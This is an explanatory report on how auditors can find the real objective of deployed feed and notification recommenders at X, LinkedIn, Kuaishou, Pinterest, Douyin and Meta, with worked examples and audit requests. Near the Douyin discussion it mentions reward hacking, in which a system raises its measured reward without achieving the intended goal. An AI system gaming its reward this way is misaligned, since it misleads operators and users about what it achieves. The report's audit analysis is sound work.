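# Auditing the objective that a deployed recommender optimises over long horizons

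## How feeds and notification systems choose, and where their objective can be found

A recommender chooses which items a user sees in a feed, or which notifications the user gets and when. Social networks, video services, shops and news apps run recommenders because they hold far more material than anyone could look through. In most of these systems, a model trained on past clicks, likes and viewing times predicts how a user will react to a new item, and the system favours the items with the best predicted reactions. Operators increasingly also train on later signals, such as whether the user comes back the next day or stops using the app. They also describe in public what their systems are for, often in terms of what is good for users over time. An audit of the objective tests whether the system pursues the purpose its operator has announced.

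People in the same company use the word "objective" to mean different things, and the differences become clear only once one has seen how the system chooses.

### One request through a feed

Take the For You feed of X, formerly Twitter. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, followed a single post through the code that X published in 2025. When a user opens the feed, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. It drops posts older than 48 hours and posts the user has already seen. A model then predicts, for each remaining post, the probability of 15 different reactions, among them a like, a reply and a repost. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

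score = w(like) × P(like) + w(reply) × P(reply) + …

The published defaults then multiply a post's score by 0.75 if it comes from an account the user does not follow, and by 0.75 if it is a reply, so a reply from such an account keeps 0.5625 of its weighted sum. Further filters can remove posts flagged as spam or violent, and the last stage mixes the highest-scoring posts with advertisements and other modules. X has since released code for a rewritten system. The notes to that code (X, 2026) describe the same kind of weighted sum, in which likes and reposts raise a post's score and blocks, mutes and reports lower it.

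The form is common. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) quotes a leaked TikTok formula with terms for likes, comments, plays and playing time. It also reports that employees typically set the weights, using user surveys, their own judgement and A/B tests (experiments that give randomly chosen groups of users different versions of the system).

Changing the weights on predicted reactions can reverse a feed's ranking, as two hypothetical posts show. Post A has a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply; post B has 4 per cent and 3 per cent. With equal weights, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.07, so A ranks first. Bekavac and Mayer relay a report that, in weights published alongside Twitter's 2023 code, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. With that weighting, A scores 0.37 and B scores 0.85, so B ranks first even though the predictions are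 the same. An auditor who examined only the prediction model would miss the weights, where someone decided how much replies matter.

### One decision to send or hold

A notification system, unlike a feed, can choose to show nothing. *Should I send this notification?* (O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes Twitter's system, which periodically goes through all users and skips anyone who has reached a daily limit. For everyone else, it ranks the available posts and decides whether to send the top one. If it sends a notification, it records whether the user opens it. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists three actions for LinkedIn's system: a badge on the app icon, a push notification, or nothing. *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents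 a system at the Chinese video app Douyin that also sets when it will next consider the same user.

The vocabulary for such repeated decisions comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems on the consequences of their actions. The state is the information the system has about the user at a given moment. LinkedIn's includes how many notifications the user got in recent hours and how long ago they last visited. The policy is the rule, possibly random, for choosing an action given the state. An early published example of this set-up is *Horizon*, the platform that Facebook described in 2018. Its policy compared the estimated long-run value of sending a notification with that of dropping it, and sent the notification when the difference passed a threshold.

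A reward is a number that the training computation credits to a step, and it need not record something a user did. LinkedIn's rewards combine real visits, a penalty for volume, and clicks predicted by other models, so the system learns partly from an older system's predictions.

The transition is how the current state and the action lead to the next state, usually with some randomness. Twitter's version tracked a streak, the number of notifications in a row that the user had opened or had ignored. An opened notification extends a run of opens, an ignored one ends it, and a hold leaves the streak unchanged. Users on a run of ignored notifications opened the next one less often. If the ignored notifications cause some of that decline, a notification sent today can make the user less likely to open later ones.

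Whether the system takes such a cost into account depends on the discount factor, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. O'Brien and colleagues maximise the expected value of

y₀ + γy₁ + γ²y₂ + …

where each y is 1 if the user opens that notification and 0 otherwise. At γ = 0 only the first term survives and the system is myopic. It then always sends, since a notification that goes out has some chance of an open, however slim, and one that stays in the queue has none.

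A system with a discount factor γ above zero takes future rewards into account, though perhaps less far ahead than one would guess. With one decision a day and γ = 0.99, a reward a year away counts for about 2.5 per cent of the same reward today. O'Brien and colleagues concede that the true factor may be very close to 1, because the company cares whether the user is still there in a year, but that such a value is hard to measure and optimise. Many systems also limit how far ahead they sum rewards. LinkedIn's stops after a fixed number of steps. Zhang and colleagues give long-term re-engagement as the purpose of Douyin's notifications, but define the return over a period such as one day. When an operator calls a system long-term, an auditor can usefully ask how many steps the sum contains.

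### Four things that people call the objective

The stated objective is what the operator says the system is meant to achieve. O'Brien and colleagues describe the objective of Twitter's notifications as providing compelling and timely content that users value, so that those users stay on the platform.

The trained signal is a narrower thing: the labels, rewards and weights that actually enter the training computation. Here it was discounted opens.

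The selection criterion is the set of metrics that people or tuning software use to decide which version of the system to keep. In its A/B tests, Twitter's team measured how many users came to the service each day, how many kept notifications switched on, and what share of notifications users opened.

These three differ, so a manager, an engineer and the person who approves launches could each truthfully give a different answer when asked what the system optimises. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that discounted opens are "still not the true objective", since a user can open a notification and get nothing out of it. They trained on opens because they could see no clear way to optimise the broader measures directly.

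The gap between training and selection had practical consequences in Twitter's 33-day experiment. All figures here are relative to the older system, which sent a notification when the predicted chance of an open passed a fixed threshold. A version that sent everything, with the daily limit raised by two, increased daily users by 0.50 per cent and cut the open rate by 15.5 per cent. One learned policy sent 5.8 per cent fewer notifications, raised the open rate by 8 per cent and increased daily users by 0.20 per cent. Another raised the open rate by 14.7 per cent but reduced daily users by 0.22 per cent. Both learned policies maximised the same discounted opens, but they differed in the daily limit and in an assumption about how far notifications cause later behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues preferred the policy that improved every measure, which seems sensible, but a team that looked only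 at daily users would have chosen the version that sent everything. An auditor could not have worked out from the reward function which of these would be released to the public.

In a fourth sense, the effective objective is the one that best predicts the system's choices, including when conditions change. There may be more than one, or none. The version that sends everything shows how there can be more than one. Sending everything is the best policy for a system with γ = 0, and also for a system with a high γ whose model of users assumes that notifications have no after-effects, because then there is no future harm to weigh. The two systems make identical choices on the same users, so a person with only the record of sends could not tell which system had produced it.

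The effective objective can also change while the trained model stays the same. Douyin's reward is user activity minus a weighted penalty for users disabling notifications. Zhang and colleagues draw the weight at random between 0 and 1 during training so that the operator can set it in the running system without retraining. Someone who read the training code would learn that disabling notifications counts against a send, but not how much it currently counts.

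### Who can look, and at what

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access that an auditor can have to an AI system. With black-box access, the auditor can only supply inputs and study outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the whole model, including its learned parameters, and train it further. Grey-box access is anything between the two. Outside-the-box access covers material around the model, such as source code, training data, documentation and internal test results.

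That last kind probably matters most for an audit of the objective. Twitter's learned policy ran as a lookup table of thresholds, one for each type of user and length of streak. An auditor with full white-box access to the table would see every number that determined whether a notification was sent, but not the reward or discount factor, which were part of the computation that produced the table.

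Four sorts of auditor come into question, and their views of the system differ a good deal.

| Auditor | What they can see | What holds them back |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | Code, training data, live settings, experiment records, the staff who made the decisions | It judges its own work |
| A hired auditor | Whatever the audit requires, including databases, test environments and staff | The operator pays, and supplies the benchmarks |
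| A regulator | Explanations and data that it has the power to demand | It has to know what to ask for |
| An outside researcher | Public statements, published code, what reaches users' accounts; sometimes data obtained under a legal right | No view of live settings or launch decisions, unless a data request covers them |

The legal rights to inspect these systems come from the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to meet special duties, including paying for an independent audit every year. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) specifies that the auditor should be able to request data, inspect algorithmic systems and their test environments, and question competent staff. In principle, this access covers both the trained signal and the selection criterion. However, under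 the same regulation, auditors base their criteria on the benchmarks that the provider itself uses to monitor compliance, and the audit covers the provider's legal duties, not whether a feed serves the purpose claimed for it.

Nineteen providers published the first round of audit reports at the end of 2024. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), which reviews most of them, describes auditors as reluctant to interpret the law or seriously assess systemic risks, especially around recommenders. The Knight-Georgetown Institute compared the audits of recommender duties and found that their effectiveness depended on the auditing firm and how it defined its terms.

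Regulators can go further under Article 40 of the Act, reprinted in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*. It requires large platforms to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their recommenders when the Commission or the responsible national authority asks. It also gives vetted researchers a way to obtain non-public data to study systemic risks.

Everyone else has to audit the system from outside. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system and because an AI system is easy to query repeatedly. A recommender is harder to query repeatedly under the same conditions, since each visit changes the account's history. An outsider also cannot tell from a post's absence whether a filter removed it or a low weight placed it too far down the feed to be seen.

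Published code is only of limited help in finding the objective. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where X's running code depends on something missing from the release. One of these is the set of 30 ranking weights, which are all 0.0 in the public version, while the real values are in a configuration outside it. Readers of the code can therefore see which reactions X predicts, but not which of them it rewards.

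### An invented notification system

A small system, invented for illustration, gives these terms something to work on. No company runs it and its numbers come from no data.

Each day a user is either fresh or tired of notifications. The system observes which, then either sends a notification or holds it. It sends with probability 0.8 to a fresh user and 0.3 to a tired one. The user is tired the next day with probability 0.6 after a send and 0.2 after a hold. The operator says the system serves users' long-term interest.

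| User today | Action | Probability of the action | Tired tomorrow | Fresh tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Send | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Fresh | Hold | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Tired | Send | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Tired | Hold | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The third column is the policy and the last two are the transitions. Tomorrow's state depends only on today's action, which is simpler than real behaviour. A tired user whom the system leaves alone recovers overnight four times out of five, and no user ever quits permanently. The set-up includes a stated objective but no reward, no discount factor and no explanation of why the operator kept this version over another.

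## How later visits and lost users become a training signal

The operator of the hypothetical system says that it serves users' long-term interest, but training requires a numerical signal. Operators often use retention (whether a user returns within a set period) or its opposite, churn (whether the user stops returning). Both can be measured from server logs, without a survey. Training a model on them is harder, and the usual workarounds change the signal the model learns from.

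### Why a return visit makes a poor label

A click arrives within seconds of the recommendation that led to it, but a return visit arrives hours or days later, after many other recommendations. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) deals with an extreme case, a system that recommends shows to increase activity over the next 60 days. The full record for a new show takes two months to collect, so the system revises its estimate of the show's value as early data comes in.

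Return visits are also noisy. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) notes that retention differs between weekdays and weekends, moves with events outside the app, and is high among very active users anyway. Changing a recommender has a tiny effect by comparison. *SWIM* (2026) reports a week-long test on 5 per cent of the traffic of a feed at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, where the feed has more than 400 million daily users. Seven-day retention rose by 0.048 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.09, so the true effect could be a fifth of the estimate or nearly twice as large. If a test of that size can barely measure the average effect, one person's return gives almost no information about any one video.

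Then there is the question of credit. Someone watches forty videos on Monday and comes back on Tuesday, and the log does not show which of the forty, if any, brought them back. Reinforcement learning calls this the credit assignment problem. Its standard remedy is to estimate, for each state and action, the total discounted reward that will follow. This estimate, written Q, should satisfy the Bellman equation:

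Q(state, action) = expected reward before the next decision + γ × expected Q of the best action in the next state

With such an estimate, the computation can account for an action's later effects without waiting for all of them to happen. If tired users visit less, the computation immediately assigns a lower value to an action that makes tiredness more likely.

Suppose the invented system's operator rewards visits, counting 1 for each day the user opens the app. This is only one way to fill the gap in the set-up. Let a fresh user visit with probability 0.5 after a send and 0.3 after a hold, and a tired user with probability 0.2 after a send and 0.1 after a hold. At γ = 0 the system always sends, because a send raises today's chance of a visit in both states.

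Now set γ to 0.9 and consider the rule "send to fresh users, hold for tired ones". Write D for the extra discounted visits that the system can expect from a user who is fresh today rather than tired. Today's difference is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Tomorrow the fresh user, who has just had a notification, will be fresh with probability 0.4, against 0.8 for the tired user whom the system left alone, so part of the lead disappears:

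D = 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.4 × D, which gives D ≈ 0.294

A send raises the probability that the user is tired tomorrow by 0.4, which reduces discounted future visits by 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.294, or about 0.106. Sending to a fresh user gains 0.2 visits today, which outweighs that loss, but sending to a tired user gains only 0.1. A small change in the discount factor, from γ = 0.9 to 0.8, lowers the loss to about 0.097 and makes sending to tired users worthwhile. The invented system's policy sends to tired users 30 per cent of the time, so it does not exactly follow the best rule for either discount factor.

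### Return time at Kuaishou

*Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Song and colleagues, 2019), an early proposal for feeds, used a reward that added up clicks, browsing depth and the reciprocal of the time between visits, each with a chosen weight. Because of the reciprocal, cutting an absence from two hours to one raises the reward far more than cutting it from twenty days to ten, so the reward mostly depends on people who already visit often.

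RLUR, which Cai and colleagues developed at Kuaishou, minimises return time instead. A session starts when the user opens the app. At each request for more videos, eight models predict the user's reactions to every candidate, including watch time, likes, follows and comments. The policy gives each of the eight predictions a weight between 0 and 4, and the user gets the six videos with the highest weighted sums. The policy chooses new weights at every request, based on the user's state, so an auditor has no fixed set of weights to inspect.

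Return time, T, is the gap between the last request of one session and the first request of the next. The goal is to minimise

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

with γ = 0.95 between sessions and no discount within a session. A discount at every request would make the eventual return count for little in the choice of the first videos: after 20 requests at 0.95, only 36 per cent of it would be left.

Counting by sessions also makes the horizon in days differ from user to user. The weight on a future return time halves after about 14 sessions, which is under three days for someone who opens the app five times a day and about three months for someone who opens it once a week. Cai and colleagues chose a discount factor of 0.95 because it outperformed other values in their system. That is a sensible engineering reason, but it doesn't show how far ahead anyone thought the system should optimise.

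The trained signal differs considerably from this goal. RLUR first divides each return time by a prediction. A model estimates the probability p that the user will return before a cut-off c, set so that 60 per cent of return times fall below it. The prediction is (1 − p) × c, a lower bound on the expected return time. The system then clips the ratio of actual to predicted time at 3.

If c is 10 hours, a regular with p = 0.8 has a predicted return time of 2 hours, and an occasional visitor with p = 0.2 has one of 8 hours. If the regular comes back after 3 hours and the occasional visitor after 12, both score 1.5. Dividing by the predicted time stops the habits of heavy users from dominating the signal, which seems reasonable. But the regular's score reaches its ceiling of 3 after 6 hours, so a return that evening and a return the next month get the same score.

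In RLUR the reward arrives with the user's next visit, and Cai and colleagues do not explain what they record if the user never returns. This matters because the system minimises a discounted sum of scores over sessions. A user who keeps returning exactly on schedule scores 1 per session, for a discounted total of 20. If a lost user's record ended with a single score of 3, the total would be 3, and losing the user would count as the better result. Presumably Kuaishou's engineers guarded against this, since daily users rose in the live test, but an auditor would want to see how.

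RLUR also adds rewards that have nothing to do with return time as such. A second estimate covers watch time in seconds, the number of likes, follows, comments and shares, and a novelty bonus. To compute the bonus, the system trains one neural network to copy the output of another, fixed one. Where the copy is poor, the user's history is unlike those in the training data, and the system earns extra credit for reaching it. The policy then minimises

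(weight × estimated return times) − (weight × estimated immediate rewards)

with both weights at 1.0. Cai and colleagues defend the additions on the ground that immediate feedback goes together with return and gives the policy something to learn from in the meantime.

A clipped score cannot exceed 3 per session, so its discounted sum cannot exceed 3 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 60, while one minute of watching adds 60 to the other estimate. The policy responds to how much each estimate changes with the ranking weights, not to its size, and Kuaishou may have rescaled the two in a step that the paper leaves out. Still, the published numbers do not rule out that a system built to improve retention learned mainly to increase watch time.

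In a simulator built from a public set of short-video logs, the extra techniques shortened return times more than looking further ahead did. Under a version with only the return-time part, users returned after 2.001 days on average at γ = 0 and after 1.961 days at γ = 0.9. Under the full method, they returned after 1.892 days. The comparison does not separate the effect of watch time from the effects of normalisation and the other additions.

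In the live test, Kuaishou split users at random between RLUR and the cross-entropy method, a search procedure that tries many settings of the ranking weights and keeps the best performers. RLUR's lead in app opens settled at 0.450 per cent. Its lead was 0.2 per cent in daily users, 0.053 per cent in next-day retention and 0.063 per cent in seven-day retention. These gaps grew slowly until day 80, rose sharply until about day 100 and then levelled off, though Cai and colleagues add that daily users and retention were still increasing. They do not explain the sharp rise. They also give no confidence intervals, saying only that a 0.01 per cent gain in retention is statistically significant on such platforms. An auditor who had measured for only a month would have found a much smaller effect. Because the two groups had different algorithms, nobody can tell from this test how much of the gain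 came from rewarding quick returns.

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes Kuaishou's successor system for its main feed. One version used only what the report calls user feedback signals, and the main measures in its live test were time in the app and seven-day retention. Retention appears there as a selection criterion, but an auditor who had read only the 2023 paper might look for it in the reward.

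### Stand-ins for retention at Pinterest

Pinterest, where users collect and browse images called Pins, does not use return visits in its main new rewards. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) define an ideal objective, a discounted count of whether the user returns within a set window, but replace it with proxies, which are measured early and stand in for a later outcome.

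To find candidates, the team studied users who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. They looked for behaviour that came before a lasting change, defined as at least three active days in each of the next two weeks. About 4 per cent of these users made the change. The team expanded 174 measures of behaviour to about a thousand by combining them, then trained a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) to predict which users would change. The model scored 0.65 to 0.70, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, so it was only accurate enough to rank candidates for a live test.

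Several measures changed sign once the team allowed for how much each user had seen. In one analysis, they ranked the day's behaviour against the user's own history. In another, they divided actions by the number of Pins shown and subtracted the user's usual rate. For example, if a user normally clicks 5 of 100 Pins in a day and today clicks 12 of 400, their clicks have gone up but their click rate has fallen from 5 per cent to 3.

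| Behaviour | Link with later activity, against the user's own history | Link with later activity, per Pin shown |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on Pins | Positive | Negative |
| Light engagement across many categories | Positive | Negative |
| Variety of Pins from which exploration starts | Positive | Negative |
| Variety of parts of the app used | Positive | Negative |
| Deep engagement across many categories | Positive | Positive |
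| Exploring from one Pin to related Pins | Positive | Positive |
| Saves | Positive | Positive |

An operator with only the first analysis could have chosen to reward clicks, but the second links a high click rate with less later activity. Neither analysis shows what happens when a system gets users to save more. As supporting evidence, Wang and colleagues report that users who open and save a Pin on Homefeed, the main feed, go on to 7.80 further feed views on average, against 4.45 from Homefeed in general. After sessions longer than five minutes, users return sooner, by about 2.2 hours at the median. Keen users probably do more of all these things, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on session length is observational. This report discusses the statistical conditions for trusting a proxy alongside the long experiments that can check them.

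The main reward adds up what a user does after a recommended Pin:

reward = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, up to the end of the session

Each r is a chosen weight if that step was a save, download or screenshot, and zero otherwise. The discount factor applies to each step within a session, so this "long-term" reward may cover only a few minutes. It reflects anything beyond the session only through the link found in the screening. Pinterest has also used labels that cover a longer period. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a model trained on whether users went back to Pins they had saved, on the same day or within seven days.

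Another of Wang and colleagues' rewards penalises each "shallow closeup", in which the user opens a Pin, leaves it within a threshold time and does nothing of note afterwards. A further reward favours Pins that the user engages with even though they resemble none of the user's known interests. Pinterest implemented this reward by doubling the weight of such examples in training.

When the feed runs, it ranks Pins by a weighted sum of predictions, as X's does, and some of those predictions now concern these downstream rewards. The team sets the weights outside the model, so part of the objective comes from tuning. It uses HyperOPT, an automatic search tool, and aims to improve retention-related metrics while keeping immediate engagement steady.

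The shallow-closeup penalty did harm when Pinterest first launched it with the same one-second threshold for every user. Overall Homefeed metrics improved, but longer measurement showed retention and engagement worsening among less active ("non-core") users. The penalty also sent more people from Homefeed into related Pins while engagement that began elsewhere in the app declined, so some of the apparent gain had only shifted from other parts of Pinterest.

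The team later repeated the analysis by user type and found that the chance of a later action rises sharply at about one second for core users but at about half a second for the rest. The system counted a 0.7-second look at a Pin by an occasional visitor as a failure, even though the visitor could have been interested. The screening had focused on barely active users, but it did not prevent this mistake because showing that a signal predicts retention does not show where to set its threshold.

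For the second launch, Pinterest set thresholds of one second for core users and half a second for others, and retuned the weights. Over a month, successful sessions rose by 0.16 per cent and total time spent by 0.35 per cent, and the trends in daily and weekly users were positive in both groups. Because the thresholds and weights changed together, the result does not show which correction mattered. Wang and colleagues give no figures for the damage from the first launch.

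The version of the deeper-session reward based on downloads and screenshots raised successful sessions on Homefeed by 0.36 per cent and weekly users by 0.1 per cent. When the team extended such rewards to the model that ranks notifications, successful sessions rose by 0.14 per cent and weekly users by about 0.11 per cent. The increase in weekly users is the better evidence, because a "successful session" is one with at least one save, download, closeup or similar action, and a system rewarded for saves and downloads can be expected to produce more of them.

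### What an interruption costs later

The credit problem is simpler in notification systems. The system either sends a notification or doesn't, and the user may visit in either case.

Twitter's system used streaks of opened and ignored notifications to estimate how much sending a notification would reduce later opens. Its logs recorded the notifications it sent but not the occasions when it held one back, so O'Brien and colleagues could not tell how much ignored notifications put people off. Someone who ignores everything on weekdays and opens everything at weekends also produces streaks, even if no notification affects the next. The researchers therefore introduced a number, κ, for the share of the correlation between streaks and later opens that they assumed to be causal. If users on a given streak open notifications half as often as usual, the system treats only a 10 per cent reduction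 as causal when κ = 0.2. When κ = 0, it treats none of the reduction as causal and sends everything.

The version that improved every measure in Twitter's experiment had κ = 0.2, while the versions with 0.4 and 0.6 lost daily users, though their daily limits also differed. The weight this system gave to the future depended on κ, an assumption about cause and effect, and the team chose its value through a live test.

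For one week, LinkedIn's system sometimes chose at random whether to send notifications to a small share of users, which produced the kind of data that Twitter lacked. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications*, Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues (2022) used these records to train a policy for messages that can wait, such as news of a colleague's work anniversary. Every few hours, the policy either sends the top message in the user's queue or holds it. The reward is 1 if the user visits before the next decision, whatever prompted the visit. Visits that would have happened anyway occur after both sends and holds, so they should roughly cancel when the system compares the two actions.

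The older system sent a message whenever the predicted short-run gain in visits passed a threshold. Compared with that system, the new policy raised the number of sessions by 0.30 per cent while sending 3.49 per cent fewer notifications, and users unfollowed notifications 4.37 per cent less often. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they trained and tested within a single week, and that measuring engagement over about a year would be costly. In their simulations, they trained 128 policies on the same data for the same reward, with different technical settings, and only 38 beat the policy that had generated the data.

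For LinkedIn's urgent notifications, Prabhakar, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combined three terms:

reward = a × visits + b × predicted click − c × (1 if the system sends)

The team took starting values for a, b and c from earlier experiments and from analyses of how each metric relates to the company's long-term goals. They then trained policies with various weights and chose among them by estimating their performance on logged data. The team discounts by elapsed time, so a user with many notifications waiting has the same horizon as a user with few. This is not true of RLUR, which discounts by session.

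LinkedIn tested two learning methods with this form of reward. Standard double Q-learning sent 7.72 per cent more notifications than the existing system and lost 0.69 per cent of weekly users. Adding conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the logged data, produced 1.73 per cent fewer notifications and 0.18 per cent more weekly users.

The successor LinkedIn described in 2025 has no fixed weights. Ocejo and colleagues train a model to reproduce logged decisions when given the returns that followed them, with a separate return for each kind of reward. In use, the operator sets a quantile for each reward, for instance near the top of the returns that usually follow in that state, and the model picks the action that tended to precede such returns. The operator can change these quantiles without retraining. This system produced 0.72 per cent more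 sessions than its predecessor. Its input includes at most 16 past decisions, and a clean-up job deletes stored sequences older than 14 days, so a user's slow drift away over several months could affect its choices only through summary features such as past visit rates.

Douyin's 2026 system gives a positive reward only when a user first becomes active in a period, and nothing for activity after that. If the period is one day, the system sums rewards only until the end of that day, but a person who disables notifications may be out of reach for months. The calculation accounts for those months only through the adjustable weight on the penalty for disabling notifications. Zhang and colleagues report that, in a 14-day test, active days rose by 0.2843 per cent and disabled notifications fell by 1.9089 per cent compared with the previous system.

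They also compared two ways of assigning credit. A version that learned directly from logged returns did well at first but then lost nearly all of its advantage, while a version that used the Bellman equation kept its gain. They still left that kind of estimate out of the component that schedules the next decision, partly because it was prone to reward hacking, in which a system raises its measured reward without achieving the intended goal.

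### What to ask the operator for

Whatever the design, an auditor should have the operator convert the discount factor and any cut-off into calendar time, separately for heavy and light users. One lost user's record is also worth following through the pipeline, from the last recommendation to the final training label, because published descriptions give the least detail about this part of the process. The other requests depend on the system.

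| Design | Ask for | What the answer would settle |
|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou's RLUR | The inputs to the return-time prediction, the label for users who never return, and how strongly each estimate responds to the ranking weights | Whether quick returns or watch time drive the ranking |
| Pinterest's downstream rewards | The screening results under both normalisations, dated serving weights, and launch results by user group across the whole app | Which behaviour the feed rewards now, and which users lose when the average improves |
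| Twitter's streak model | The value of κ, the evidence for it, and the daily limits in force | How much of the estimated future cost rests on assumption |
| LinkedIn's systems of 2022 | The reward weights, the time unit of the discount, and the policies that the team trained but rejected | How far the choice among policies, and not the reward alone, shaped what users received |
| LinkedIn's system of 2025 | The look-ahead in days and a log of the quantiles requested for each reward and user group | Which trade-off the operator was asking for on a given date |
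| Douyin's system | The length of the period and a history of the penalty weight | What price the operator put on losing the ability to reach a user |

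## Turning an operator's stated objective into a claim that can fail

The invented operator claims to serve users' long-term interest. Almost any record of sends and holds is compatible with that claim, so an auditor has to replace it with one that some possible result would contradict. The auditor has to do the same with the large operators' public statements, though some provide more usable detail than others.

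### What the operators say

Aims are the easiest statements to find. YouTube's stated goals for its recommender are to help each viewer find videos they want to watch and to maximise long-term viewer satisfaction. Meta says its overall goal for Facebook's feed is to make the app valuable to people in the long term, not only when they see a post. TikTok wants to provide "inspiring, enriching and joyful" experiences, and *Control your scroll on TikTok*, a leaflet from the New Zealand online-safety organisation Netsafe, describes safety and wellbeing as TikTok's highest priority. None of these aims specifies a unit of measurement or a time period, so nobody could say what would count as missing it.

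Wellbeing is an especially loose objective. *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* (Isola, 2026) compares the risk reports that Meta and TikTok file under the EU's Digital Services Act. Meta's reports do not treat mental wellbeing as a separate risk area. TikTok added a category for online wellbeing in 2024, along with measures such as a default screen-time setting of 60 minutes a day for minors. But a time limit is separate from the ranking, so an operator could still train the feed to fill as much of those 60 minutes as possible.

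Some statements name things that can be counted. YouTube's guide to its recommendations ties "appeal" to click-through rate, "engagement" to average view duration, and "satisfaction" to likes, dislikes and surveys. Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system*, updated in March 2025, lists predictions of whether a user will click a push notification, open the app after receiving one, or turn them off. The notes to X's 2026 code name the reactions that count for and against a post. Pinterest's engineers have gone furthest by publishing both an ideal objective and the proxies that replace it.

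Lists of inputs are the longest disclosures and the least useful for deriving a claim that can fail. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, includes the seconds a user spent on status updates in the past 14 days. The card for notifications includes the user's version of iOS. These entries describe the data the system has about a user, and a system with a quite different objective could use the same data.

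Meta also treats its aims and metrics as interchangeable. In its card for the feed, Meta says that the system orders posts by what users will find most valuable and relevant, then says that its signals help select what they are "most likely to engage with". It makes the same switch between value and estimated engagement in *Instagram Notifications AI system*. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Narayanan (2023) argues that companies rely on engagement because it is difficult to attribute long-run effects to a single ranking decision. The systems at Kuaishou and LinkedIn try to do this, so an auditor now has to check each system to see whether the operator's aim is built into its ranking.

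### What Article 27 requires, and what it leaves open

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except those run by the smallest companies, to describe the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions. The description must be in plain language and include any options users have to change the parameters. It must also explain why a user sees certain information, giving at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance.

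The article calls for reasons, but not for the weights or the objective. Meta's public account of Facebook's feed shows how much can be explained about relative importance without numbers. It sorts the most-used of over 100 prediction models into three groups by how well they indicate that a post is valuable. Predictions of clicks, viewing time and video watching are in the top group. The prediction that a user would find a post "worth your time", which is based on surveys, is in the middle group. This grouping is informative, but Meta says only that models in the top group "tend to be used most frequently", so readers can't tell how many clicks would outweigh one answer that a post was worthwhile.

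A true list can even stay the same while the objective reverses. Milli and colleagues recount that Facebook once gave every emoji reaction five times the weight of a like, and that internal evidence linked the high weight on the angry reaction to more misinformation and toxicity. Meta now uses predictions of an angry reaction to show a post to fewer people. The entry "How likely you are to react" would have been accurate in both periods.

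The notification card leaves a similar gap, because Meta could publish the same card for two systems that make opposite decisions. Suppose that a push notification has a 5 per cent chance of prompting a visit and a 0.1 per cent chance of making the user switch notifications off. The expected gain is 0.05 visits. If the system counts a switch-off as 20 lost visits, the expected loss is 0.02 visits and it should send the notification. If it counts a switch-off as 100 lost visits, the expected loss is 0.1 visits and it should not.

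### The TikTok formula

A document for TikTok's employees that leaked in 2021 was more informative than most official disclosures since. According to Smith's *How TikTok reads your mind*, it named four goals: user value, long-term user value, creator value and platform value. Inverse's *TikTok internal docs reveal just how simple it is to keep you addicted* quotes the New York Times on how the company pursued its "ultimate goal" of adding daily active users: it had chosen to optimise retention and time spent. The document also gave a formula, which Milli and colleagues reproduce:

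score = P(like) × w(like) + P(comment) × w(comment) + E(playtime) × w(playtime) + P(play) × w(play)

Here E(playtime) is the expected viewing time.

A reader can use the formula to work out what should happen and look for exceptions. If two videos match on the other terms, the one with the longer expected playtime should rank higher, provided the weight on playtime is positive. The formula has no term for shares, so a video's chance of being shared should not affect its rank by itself. It also has no term for whether users return, although retention was one of the two chosen metrics. Retention could have influenced the ranking through the choice of weights or through terms missing from the document, in which the equation is described as "highly simplified", according to Gizmodo Australia. The weights were also missing from the document. Even so, the document connected a company goal to two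 metrics and then to a score, and an auditor could have asked about each link.

TikTok's later public introduction lists more predictions, including whether a user will finish a video, skip it or mark it "Not interested". It says the system combines them into an overall score but doesn't explain how.

### Outcome, population and horizon

A claim can fail only if it specifies what to measure, for whom and over how long. One YouTube statement comes fairly close. Todd Beaupré, a director at the company, told Digiday that when YouTube experiments with showing a user less content they are likely to dislike, the user has a better experience in the long term. This specifies a change and the direction of its effect, but not a measure of "better experience" or a number of days.

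The population matters because people who leave can drop out of the count. Suppose 1,000 users have notifications switched on when a test begins. Four weeks later, 400 are active and 200 have deleted the app. The active share is 40 per cent of the original group, but 50 per cent if the operator counts only those who still have the app. A claim about retention should therefore cover everyone who was in the group when the test began, including those who later left.

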